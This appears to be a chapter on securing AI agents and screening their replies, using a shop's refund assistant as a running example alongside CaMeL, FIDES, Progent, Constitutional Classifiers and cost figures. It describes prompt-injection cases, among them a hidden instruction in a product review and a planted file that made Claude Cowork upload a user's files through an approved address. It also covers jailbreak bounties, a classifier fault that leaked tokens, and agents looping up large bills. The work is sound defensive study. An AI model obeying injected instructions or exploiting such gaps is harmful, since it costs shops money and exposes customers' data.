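The tool gets the logged-in customer's identity from the shop's login system. If the model supplied it as an argument, an injected instruction could make the model supply another customer's identity. Subtracting earlier refunds stops the assistant from refunding the same $40 kettle ten times. The tool always pays refunds to the card used for the purchase, so it has no argument for where the money goes.

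Suppose the customer with the broken kettle asks whether other buyers had the same problem. The assistant reads the product reviews, and one contains a hidden instruction to refund the reviewer's $400 order. If the model obeys and proposes that refund, the first line denies it because the order doesn't belong to the person logged in. If the hidden instruction is instead to refund $400 on the kettle order, the second line denies it because the kettle cost $40.

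The rule would allow an instruction to refund $40 on the kettle. The customer would get the price back, perhaps without asking, and the review's author would gain nothing. The rule can't determine whether the kettle is broken, so it doesn't prevent every wrong refund, but it limits the cost of each one.

In the running example, 200 attacks a month succeed when the shop has no screen, and each costs the shop $500. If all of them were single refunds, the rule would cut the monthly loss from $100,000 to at most $20,000, provided staff refused the bad ones above $100. But if one in twenty of the shop's refunds exceeds $100, staff have to review 1,000 of the about 20,000 it makes each month. At two minutes each, that is 33 hours of work, and reviewers grow careless as requests pile up.

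The first line of the rule applies a broader principle from the AWS and SANS guidance that an agent should have no more access than the person it acts for. The company should apply that person's permissions when it retrieves records, before anything reaches the model. A system prompt that tells the model to keep other customers' orders secret is no substitute, because someone may get the model to ignore it.

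The guidance also warns against combining access to sensitive data, a way to communicate with outsiders, and exposure to untrusted content in one agent. The shop's assistant has all three because it can access order records, send emails and read product reviews. A rule that lets it email only the logged-in customer's address removes most of the danger while keeping the email tool available.

### Sandboxes and network limits

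Rules on arguments work well for a refund tool, which takes two arguments, but badly for a shell, where a single command can start programs that make no further tool calls. For agents that run code, companies therefore use a sandbox, in which the operating system limits which files a program can open and which network addresses it can contact.

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code after users stopped paying attention to permission prompts. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and change those in the project folder, but has no network access by default. Because this made most commands safe to run without asking, permission prompts fell by 84 percent.

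A sandbox also protects against the failure in the earlier case, where an Anthropic employee pasted in a tester's prompt and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given those instructions would also have sent the credentials. Its remedy is to keep the credential files out of the agent's reach and block network traffic to unapproved addresses, whatever the reason for the request.

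A second incident bypassed that kind of network limit. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that can contact only approved addresses. These must include Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could make Claude upload the user's other files through that service to an attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because the address was on the approved list.

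Anthropic fixed this with a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic, which now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credentials. Anthropic concluded more broadly that approving an address grants access to every function available there. If the shop's assistant could run code and contact a payment provider, the shop would have to restrict the assistant to the shop's own account as well as to the provider's address.

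Isolation can also start too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code ran code from a project before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now reads the project's settings only after the user agrees.

These limits use almost no tokens, but they can make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. Customers' security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to rely on exported logs, which Anthropic admits are not the same as live monitoring. The standard isolation components held up while Anthropic's own proxy failed, which suggests that established isolation software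 is a better choice than custom-built parts.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

A sandbox limits what an action can reach, but the model still chooses its actions after reading untrusted text. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. One plans and calls tools without ever reading untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this idea.

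As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL's planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. If a customer asks for a summary of complaints about the kettle by email, the program might be:

```
reviews = get_reviews("kettle")
summary = reader_model("Summarise the complaints", reviews)
send_email(to=customer_address, body=summary)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. A hostile review can distort the summary, but it can't add a refund, because the planning model finished the program before any model processed the review.

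Even when the models are separated, an injection can do harm by changing a value the program uses. If a program took an email address from a document, for example, an injection could change the address without changing the program. CaMeL tags each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which could block private data from being sent to an address that came from a stranger's document.

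This design suits tasks that the model can plan from the request alone. It does not suit a request like "Do what the attached letter asks", because the right actions depend on untrusted text. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) call CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents that choose their tool calls as they go. Researchers are still extending CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies it to multi-agent systems, and *CaMeLoT* adds formal verification of the plan.

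### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control allows the agent to plan as it goes, but keeps track of what has influenced it. FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines data *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are

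$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Checking who may read an agent's output can prevent leaks even when no attacker is involved. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. Priya has sent him sales figures that Marco isn't yet allowed to see, and Marco has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes is labeled as readable only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without review.

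FIDES checks two policies before a tool runs. A consequential action, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context. A message may go out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

The first policy, applied simply, leaves the agent unable to act, because one product review in the context makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. A separate model without tools can read the text and answer a restricted question, such as whether an email reports a broken item. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. An attacker could still change the answer from no to yes, which is one reason to keep the refund rule.

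Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack and the number of injections that succeeded in a separate test. The injection counts leave out cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly, such as calls that the policy had in fact blocked.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
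| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with labels and policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack, with or without hidden variables. Hiding text recovered some of the lost tasks, but the average completion rate still fell from 84 percent to 50 percent, partly because GPT-4o often confused variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent. Newer models would probably do better still.

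However, better models can't recover all the lost tasks, because many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that querying the second model adds turns, delay and tokens, and that they did not optimise for efficiency.

*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, May 2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool also has experimental support. GitHub's connector for AI agents can label the material it returns as public and untrusted if it comes from a public repository, or as private and trusted if it comes from a private one.

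To connect another service through Microsoft's gateway, a developer must, for each tool, define the format of its results, write a function that passes labels along, and write or choose a policy. Mistakes can be dangerous because the Agent Framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. Microsoft advises against the feature for agents that have no privileged tools or that read only from one trusted source.

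Later research addresses two weaknesses of labels. *APPA* (2026), whose corresponding author works at the software company Archestra, replaces the usual refusal with a way for the agent to recover and continue. It completed between 64.2 and 91 percent of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) argue that labels must also follow text that a model has reworded, text that merely influenced a decision, and text that returns from memory in a later session. Their system detected such influence far more reliably than a FIDES-style baseline, but it works offline, so it helps with audits and can't block calls.

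### Rules written for each task

The refund rule is the same for every customer. Fixed rules are harder to write for an office assistant, because sending an email is right for some tasks and wrong for others. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a separate set of rules for each task, naming the allowed tools and the permitted values of their arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call, blocks anything that no rule allows, and returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

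The agent may learn during a task that it needs another tool, and an injected instruction may claim the same thing. Progent lets the language model propose new rules, but a solver, a program that can settle whether a logical statement always holds, compares them with the old ones. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that rules $P$ allow, the new rules $P'$ take effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

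Restricting messages to one named recipient meets this condition. Adding an email tool doesn't, so it needs approval. Only 6 percent of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

With GPT-4o and a simulated user who approved everything, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with little effect on task completion. The rate was 2.5 percent when the initial rules were never updated, and zero with careful human review. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules stopped all of them, though *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that such rules are error-prone too.

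Progent's approval step suits an employee supervising an assistant better than it suits a shop, because a customer should not approve a larger refund. The shop would have to send such requests to staff or refuse them automatically. Automatic refusal was the safest of the settings that needed no human.

ClawGuard also derives rules from the user's request before any tool runs, and asks the user to confirm them once. Fixed company rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, always take priority. Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five recent models. Even without it, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack from web pages and documents. ClawGuard helped more against instructions hidden in add-on tools and in skills, which are files that teach an agent a procedure. On three benchmarks of such attacks, the average share prevented rose from 57–76 percent to 87–94 percent.

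ClawGuard increased token use by about 5 percent. When it refused every call that needed approval, agents kept 87.4 percent of their normal performance, and with up to three approvals per task they kept 95.1 percent. ClawGuard also refused all such calls in the security tests, so those results apply to the setting with 87.4 percent performance. Performance fell most on web tasks, because they involve many outside addresses that nobody can list in advance.

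*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives its rules from an agent's past behaviour, since nobody could list every destination a travel assistant might look up. The software records the agent at work during a trial period, generalises from the inputs it observes, and maps which tool calls normally follow which. Afterwards, it can raise an alert or stop the agent when a call doesn't fit. The method assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the trial, and a legitimate request that never came up in the trial may look like a violation.

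### Tasks lost and tokens spent

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared several of these designs on the same AgentDojo tasks, using 15 open models with at most 35 billion parameters. The last column shows the tokens per attempt divided by the share of tasks completed under attack.

| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per completed task |
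|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% | 28,000 | 56,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.9% | 63,400 | 156,000 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.1% | 93,700 | 344,000 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 | 59,000 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but it used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent and, when there was no attack, completed less than half as many tasks. Small models often failed to write the working program that CaMeL requires, and each repair took more calls. One model's programs failed to run in 68 percent of attempts. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, because a program is longer than an ordinary tool call.

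Xu and colleagues were comparing rival systems with their own, CapLite, and they used much smaller models than most companies rent. Within one family of models, the share of failed CaMeL programs fell from 22.9 to 3.3 percent as the models grew, so a leading commercial model should lose far fewer tasks. But in another family, the success rate of attacks on Progent rose from 3.0 to 14.2 percent as the models grew, because the larger models followed injected instructions more readily and their rules didn't make up for it.

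CapLite saves tokens because code, not a model, writes its security rules. Before reading any tool result, the model lists every action that would change something, and nothing can add to that list later. Code then allows an action only if the user's request contains each value that determines whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. If a value is missing, the assistant has to ask the user.

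A customer who writes "Please refund my broken kettle" gives neither an order number nor an amount, so CapLite would have to ask the customer to confirm both, a small burden for one refund. In the tests, nobody answered such questions, and this accounted for 8 to 12 percent of CapLite's failures. More often, CapLite failed because the model had left a necessary action out of its plan.

The shop doesn't need any of these designs for its refund tool. Its hand-written rule uses no tokens when it allows a call, and a denial adds at most one more pass of the main model. But the rule saves little money compared with a judge. Judging every refund and email would cost $80 a month, which might pay for an hour of an engineer's time, and writing, testing and maintaining the rule will take longer than that. The shop must also revise the rule when it starts to refund postage or accept gift cards, or the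 assistant will refuse refunds that customers are owed. The rule is still worth having because it is reliable.

### What rules can't express

Suppose a customer asks when the kettle will arrive, and the assistant misreads the question and refunds $40. The refund satisfies every part of the rule because the order belongs to the customer, the amount is correct and no approval is needed. To catch the mistake, a model or a person has to compare the tool call with what the customer wanted.

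Zhao and colleagues found the same limit in ClawGuard. Its rules missed six attacks that changed the content of the work rather than the tools involved. One made an agent give some websites a high score without reviewing them, and another slanted a health document towards natural remedies. Each was disguised as a company policy or style guide. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that steer an agent towards one legitimate option over another, such as a particular hotel, because the agent needs permission to book any of them.

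Rules and judges therefore work well in sequence. The rule runs first because it costs almost nothing to run, and the judge reads only the calls that the rule allows. The rule also limits how much money the judge's errors can lose. If a judge misses 17 percent of harmful refunds and each one it misses costs the shop $500, the shop loses an average of $85 per attempt. A rule that caps refunds at $100 reduces that average to at most $17.

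There is no such cap on the wording of a message. A rule can restrict an email to the logged-in customer, but it can't stop the email from promising them a free kettle.

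## Screening replies at low cost

An assistant can follow every rule about tools and still send a reply that harms someone or costs the shop money. The shop wants to stop four kinds of reply: dangerous content, leaked data, unauthorised promises and off-topic work. Each kind calls for a different check, and some of these checks don't need a language model.

| Unwanted reply | Example | Suitable check | Main weakness |
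|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | Instructions for making a weapon | Classifier trained on labelled examples | Needs retraining when the rules change |
| Leaked data | Another customer's address | Pattern matching, plus a comparison with the customer's own record | Misses data with no fixed form |
| Unauthorised promise | A free kettle | Fixed wording for refunds and prices | Covers only the situations the shop foresaw |
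| Off-topic work | A history essay | Language model given a written policy | Slower and dearer than a trained classifier |

Card numbers and email addresses have a recognisable form, so a few lines of code can find them at almost no cost. The code also has to check whose data it has found, because masking every address would hide a customer's own delivery address in a reply about their order. The shop can let through anything that matches the logged-in customer's record and mask the rest. Names and street addresses follow no fixed pattern, so finding them takes a trained model. Microsoft's *Content filter* describes a filter of this kind that Microsoft offers for replies, and AWS suggests one for call centres that summarise customers' conversations.

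For promises, the shop can use sentences that a person wrote in advance. The main model picks an outcome such as `refund_approved`, `refund_refused` or `ask_staff`, and the shop's software inserts the matching sentence. The model may still pick the wrong outcome, but code can compare its choice with the order record. This only works if the rest of the reply is also fixed or checked, since the model could otherwise promise a free kettle in the next sentence.

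Checking inputs is a cheaper way to stop off-topic work, but checking replies is still useful where an ordinary question can lead to a forbidden answer. In one AWS example, a bank checks both customers' questions and the assistant's answers to block illegal investment advice.

### A wrong answer about refunds

Companies can be liable for what their chatbots write, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

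Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

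Rivers awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation, because the company failed to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. He did not treat the chatbot's words as a contract. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that could show it had tested its reply checks might be in a stronger position, though this case doesn't settle that.

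The chatbot's reply was wrong but polite and otherwise harmless, so a classifier for dangerous content would have passed it. Catching the error requires comparing the reply with the policy. Microsoft's groundedness detection flags statements that the source documents don't support, but it is available only for streamed replies and only in four regions.

### Checks that read a written policy

Some rules are too loose to check by matching fixed wording and too specific to one company for a ready-made classifier. For these, a language model can read the company's policy together with the reply. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open models built for this, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each takes a policy and a text, and returns a label with its reasoning. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled under the policy,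 so a new rule requires new labels and more training. With a model that reads the policy, a shop that extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days only has to edit a sentence in the policy.

The flexibility reduces accuracy somewhat. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models applied several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model achieved this for 46.3 percent of texts and the smaller for 43.6 percent, about the same as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 with reasoning. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these scores. With five policies and independent errors, for example, 46.3 percent would correspond to about 86 percent on each policy, which would still be far too low for a check that blocks replies on its own. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained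 on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

These models may also be open to manipulation. A chat test used messages designed to make the model print a phrase that its instructions forbade. The smaller model resisted 51 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the general model it came from. OpenAI doesn't recommend either safeguard model for chat, and the test didn't measure classification. The result could still matter for checking replies, because an attacker may have influenced the text that the model reads.

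Cost is the other limit. OpenAI reports that in some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of total compute. To reduce this, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model checks. It also sometimes runs the reasoning model in the background while the user reads the reply. If the shop used its judge to compare every reply with its policy, its model bill would rise by a tenth.

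### Holding a reply or checking it as it streams

Most assistants stream their replies, showing the text as the model writes it. The software can wait for the whole reply and check it once, check each piece before showing it, or show everything immediately and check it in the background.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two of these modes. By default, Bedrock scans each piece of the reply before releasing it, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, it sends text immediately and blocks the rest if it finds a problem. AWS doesn't support masking data in that mode, presumably because the customer may already have read it. Microsoft offers a similar pair of modes, and its *Content filtering* says the asynchronous filter signals a violation within about 1,000 characters. That is roughly 250 tokens, more than half of a typical 400-token reply from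 the shop's assistant. Both companies still charge for a blocked reply.

Checking by sentence is a compromise. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each sentence while a checking model reads the reply up to that point and the main model continues writing. Suppose the shop's model writes 20 sentences in two seconds and each check takes 0.3 seconds. If several checks can run at once, the customer sees the first sentence after 0.4 seconds and the last after 2.3. If the software waited to check the whole reply, the customer would see nothing until 2.3 seconds. If the sentence checks had to run one after another, they would take six seconds in total and fall behind the main model.

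Repeated checks give a harmless reply more chances to trigger a false alarm. WildGuard, a classifier designed for complete replies, had an F1 score of 0.954 on Yu and colleagues' own benchmark when it checked each reply once. When it checked the replies sentence by sentence, it flagged 45 percent of the harmless ones at least once. SentGuard is trained on unfinished replies to avoid this. Averaged over five benchmarks, it caught 90.5 percent of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of safe ones. That false-alarm rate would still be too high for most companies, although the benchmarks contain far more sensitive material than ordinary traffic does. StreamGuard, described in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), predicts whether the rest of an unfinished reply is likely to be harmful, so it can intervene earlier.

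Repeated checks can also cost more. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if a monitor rereads the whole conversation at each turn, its total input grows with the square of the conversation's length, as the main model's does. The same happens within a reply if a check starts again after every sentence. For 20 sentences of 20 tokens each, the check reads 4,200 tokens instead of 400, unless it can reuse its earlier calculations.

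The best choice depends on how much harm a short passage can do. A single line can expose an address or promise a refund, so the shop should hold back at least each full sentence until the check finishes. Dangerous technical instructions usually take many sentences to become useful, so stopping them partway still prevents most of the harm.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how the cost of screening every reply has fallen. Anthropic built them to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful answers despite its safety training. The main target was universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons.

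In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and replies for both kinds of subject, and the researchers translated and paraphrased them for variety. They then trained one classifier to read requests and another to read replies. When the rules change, new training data can be generated the same way, without people labelling thousands of examples.

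The reply classifier scores the reply after every token. It is trained to estimate from an unfinished reply whether the complete one will be harmful, and it can reuse its earlier calculations as the reply grows. If the score passes a threshold, the software stops the reply.

In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. They raised the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 real conversations sampled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to do the same job, used more compute, refused more often and stopped fewer attacks.

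Refusals can cost a company far more than the compute needed to run classifiers. If the same percentages applied to the shop, the classifiers would add $4,740 a month to its model bill, but turning away about 3,800 customers would cost $19,000.

Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack an earlier classifier-guarded prototype, which refused about 44 percent of traffic. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours. The evidence from human attackers therefore comes from a different system than the one with low running costs. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. Sharma and colleagues do not report it, so it may come from a later round.

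One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault. The classifier had flagged the replies correctly, but the software let through up to 128 more tokens before it stopped. A company that streams replies should therefore test both that the classifier raises a flag and that the flag stops the text.

### Two stages and who pays for them

The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), combined the two classifiers into a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. This helps because some replies only look harmful in context. For example, "Yes, we can do that" looks harmless unless the classifier can also see that the customer asked for a refund on a three-year-old kettle. The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but it used 50 percent more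 compute because a larger model now read every reply.

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. It reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. Auto mode's judge for tool calls has two stages for the same reason. If $c_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ the cost of the second and $e$ the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates, the average cost is

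$$\bar{c} = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In this system, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. Counting the second stage's cost as 1, the average is

$$\bar{c} = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.433$$

The cheap first-stage classifier accounts for 0.333 of this, or 77 percent, because it reads all the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report the same share. Halving the classifier's cost would save 38 percent, while halving the share of exchanges it escalates would save 12 percent.

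This system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Its second-stage classifier, which is newer and better optimised, would have achieved a factor of three by itself, so the first stage contributed only a further factor of 1.8, compared with the 2.3 that the formula predicts. Either the published ratios are rough or running two stages uses compute that the formula leaves out.

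### How a probe removes most of the first-stage cost

Since the first stage costs the most, the biggest saving comes from making it almost free. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reuses the main model's activations. For each token $t$, the probe collects the activations from all the model's layers into one long list of numbers, $a_t$. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

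$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b \qquad\qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A high score on a single token could be a fluke, so training uses the average of $z_t$ over 16 tokens, written $\bar{z}_t$. In use, the software keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

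Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Training is harder, because each example has one label for the whole exchange while the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving them low scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

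$$\lambda_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar{z}_k}}$$

Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, the token with the highest score gets the most weight, so training heavily penalises a confident false alarm. This suits streaming, where one alarm stops the rest of the reply.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe missed roughly 1.4 percent of attacks. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Because the probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. These tests can't confirm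 this, because people had designed the attacks against other systems.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5 percent of them to the Haiku classifier. The decision on those exchanges then depends on a weighted average of both scores, with 55 percent of the weight on the probe. With $c_1$ close to zero, the formula gives an average cost of 0.055, about an eighth of the previous 0.433, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. The second stage now accounts for nearly all of the cost, so halving the share of exchanges that the probe escalates would almost halve the total.

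Google has obtained similar results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes outperformed prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further, although the margin of error was wide. Google's researchers relied on the probe alone when its score was very high or very low and escalated only the cases in between. Anthropic's system escalates every high score, so its larger classifier also checks the cases the probe scores as most likely to be harmful.

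### How the four systems compare

Cunningham and colleagues measured compute relative to their own version of the older design, which has separate classifiers for requests and replies. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack strategy that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
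|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier, but that classifier used the most compute of the four. The final system needs about a twenty-ninth of the compute of the older design. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1 percent to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a main model that uses less compute, since the Haiku classifier would still need the same amount.

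The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, during which the system recorded its decisions without enforcing them. It would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, so the second stage released more than 99 percent of the exchanges that the probe escalated. Anthropic reports this as an 87 percent drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. However, two of the intermediate systems refused less, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent. The probe saved a great deal of compute but does not appear to have reduced refusals further, though the measurements come from different periods and models.

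### What paid attackers found

Anthropic ran the security tests as a bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. Participants tried to get the protected model to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from an unprotected model's answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. Rewards for the final system went up to $35,000, with the largest for strategies that worked on the most questions.

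The participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions at half the unprotected model's level of detail.

Finding one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is good evidence that breaking the system takes a lot of effort, but weaker evidence that it is safer than earlier versions. The same number of attempts would have produced one or two such vulnerabilities at the earlier two-stage system's rate, and three or four at the oldest design's rate, so finding only one could easily be luck. A bounty also doesn't attract every capable attacker. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools, although none of the bounty's participants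 had.

### What a shop can copy

These error rates don't apply to the shop's refund policy because all the tests concern weapons-related content. Ordinary customers rarely discuss anything close to that, so a classifier rarely needs to flag their conversations. But refunds come up constantly at a shop, and the reply "we'll refund your $40" can be right for one customer and wrong for the next. A classifier needs the order record, not just the conversation, to distinguish these cases.

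The false positive rate also depends on which weapons the rules cover. Sharma and colleagues' improved method had a rate of 0.38 percent on real traffic when the rules covered only chemical weapons, and about 1.74 percent when they also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The shop would have to measure its own rate before blocking anything. It could use Bedrock's detect mode, which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes.

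The shop can't build a probe because it has no access to its main model's activations, but it can still check replies in two stages. If it ran its $0.0002 screen on every reply and sent 5 percent to the $0.002 judge, the average cost would be $0.0003 per reply, or $300 a month instead of $2,000 for judging everything. The screen would account for two-thirds of the $300.

A very small model may be enough for the first stage, depending on what it has to detect. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tested monitors that read conversations step by step, measuring how often they scored a random harmful case above a random harmless one. For harmful tasks split into smaller parts, the figure stayed at 90 percent or more even with a 2-billion-parameter model. For injections, the better of two monitors scored 98 percent with a 27-billion-parameter model and 81 percent with a 2-billion-parameter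 model.

A keyword filter could replace the screen by sending the judge only replies that mention a refund, a price or a gift. The filter itself would cost almost nothing, but the total cost would be lower than with the screen only if fewer than 15 percent of replies contained such words. At 20 percent, the judge would cost $400 a month. The filter would also miss promises that avoid the listed words, such as "the next one is on us".

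## Limits on spending and attacks that run up the bill

The checks described so far test whether a message, a tool call or a reply is acceptable. They don't limit how many times the assistant repeats its loop, so an assistant that does only permitted things can still run up a large bill. It may be stuck on a task, or an outsider may be prolonging the work on purpose. An attack that runs up a service's bill rather than taking it offline is called denial of wallet.

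### Bills from real incidents

Most of the documented bills come from accidents. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes his own. While he was travelling, OpenAI's coding agent Codex kept reviewing the same data, and his account bought more credit $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. He paid just under $500 and got no refund. In *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, lost $1,000 in one weekend. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* reports that his account refilled automatically in steps of $1,000. He had no spending limit, although many of his staff do.

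*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a much larger case secondhand, from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. An agent at a financial company repeatedly tried and failed to repair a damaged accounting record. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour and cost about $50,000. That is over $3 per call, far more than a typical model call costs, so other cloud services may account for much of the bill.

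*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from public fault reports on GitHub, covering 21 software projects for building agents. Overruns keep happening across independent projects, but the collection can't show how common they are, because Khan searched for overruns and had no data from closed commercial platforms.

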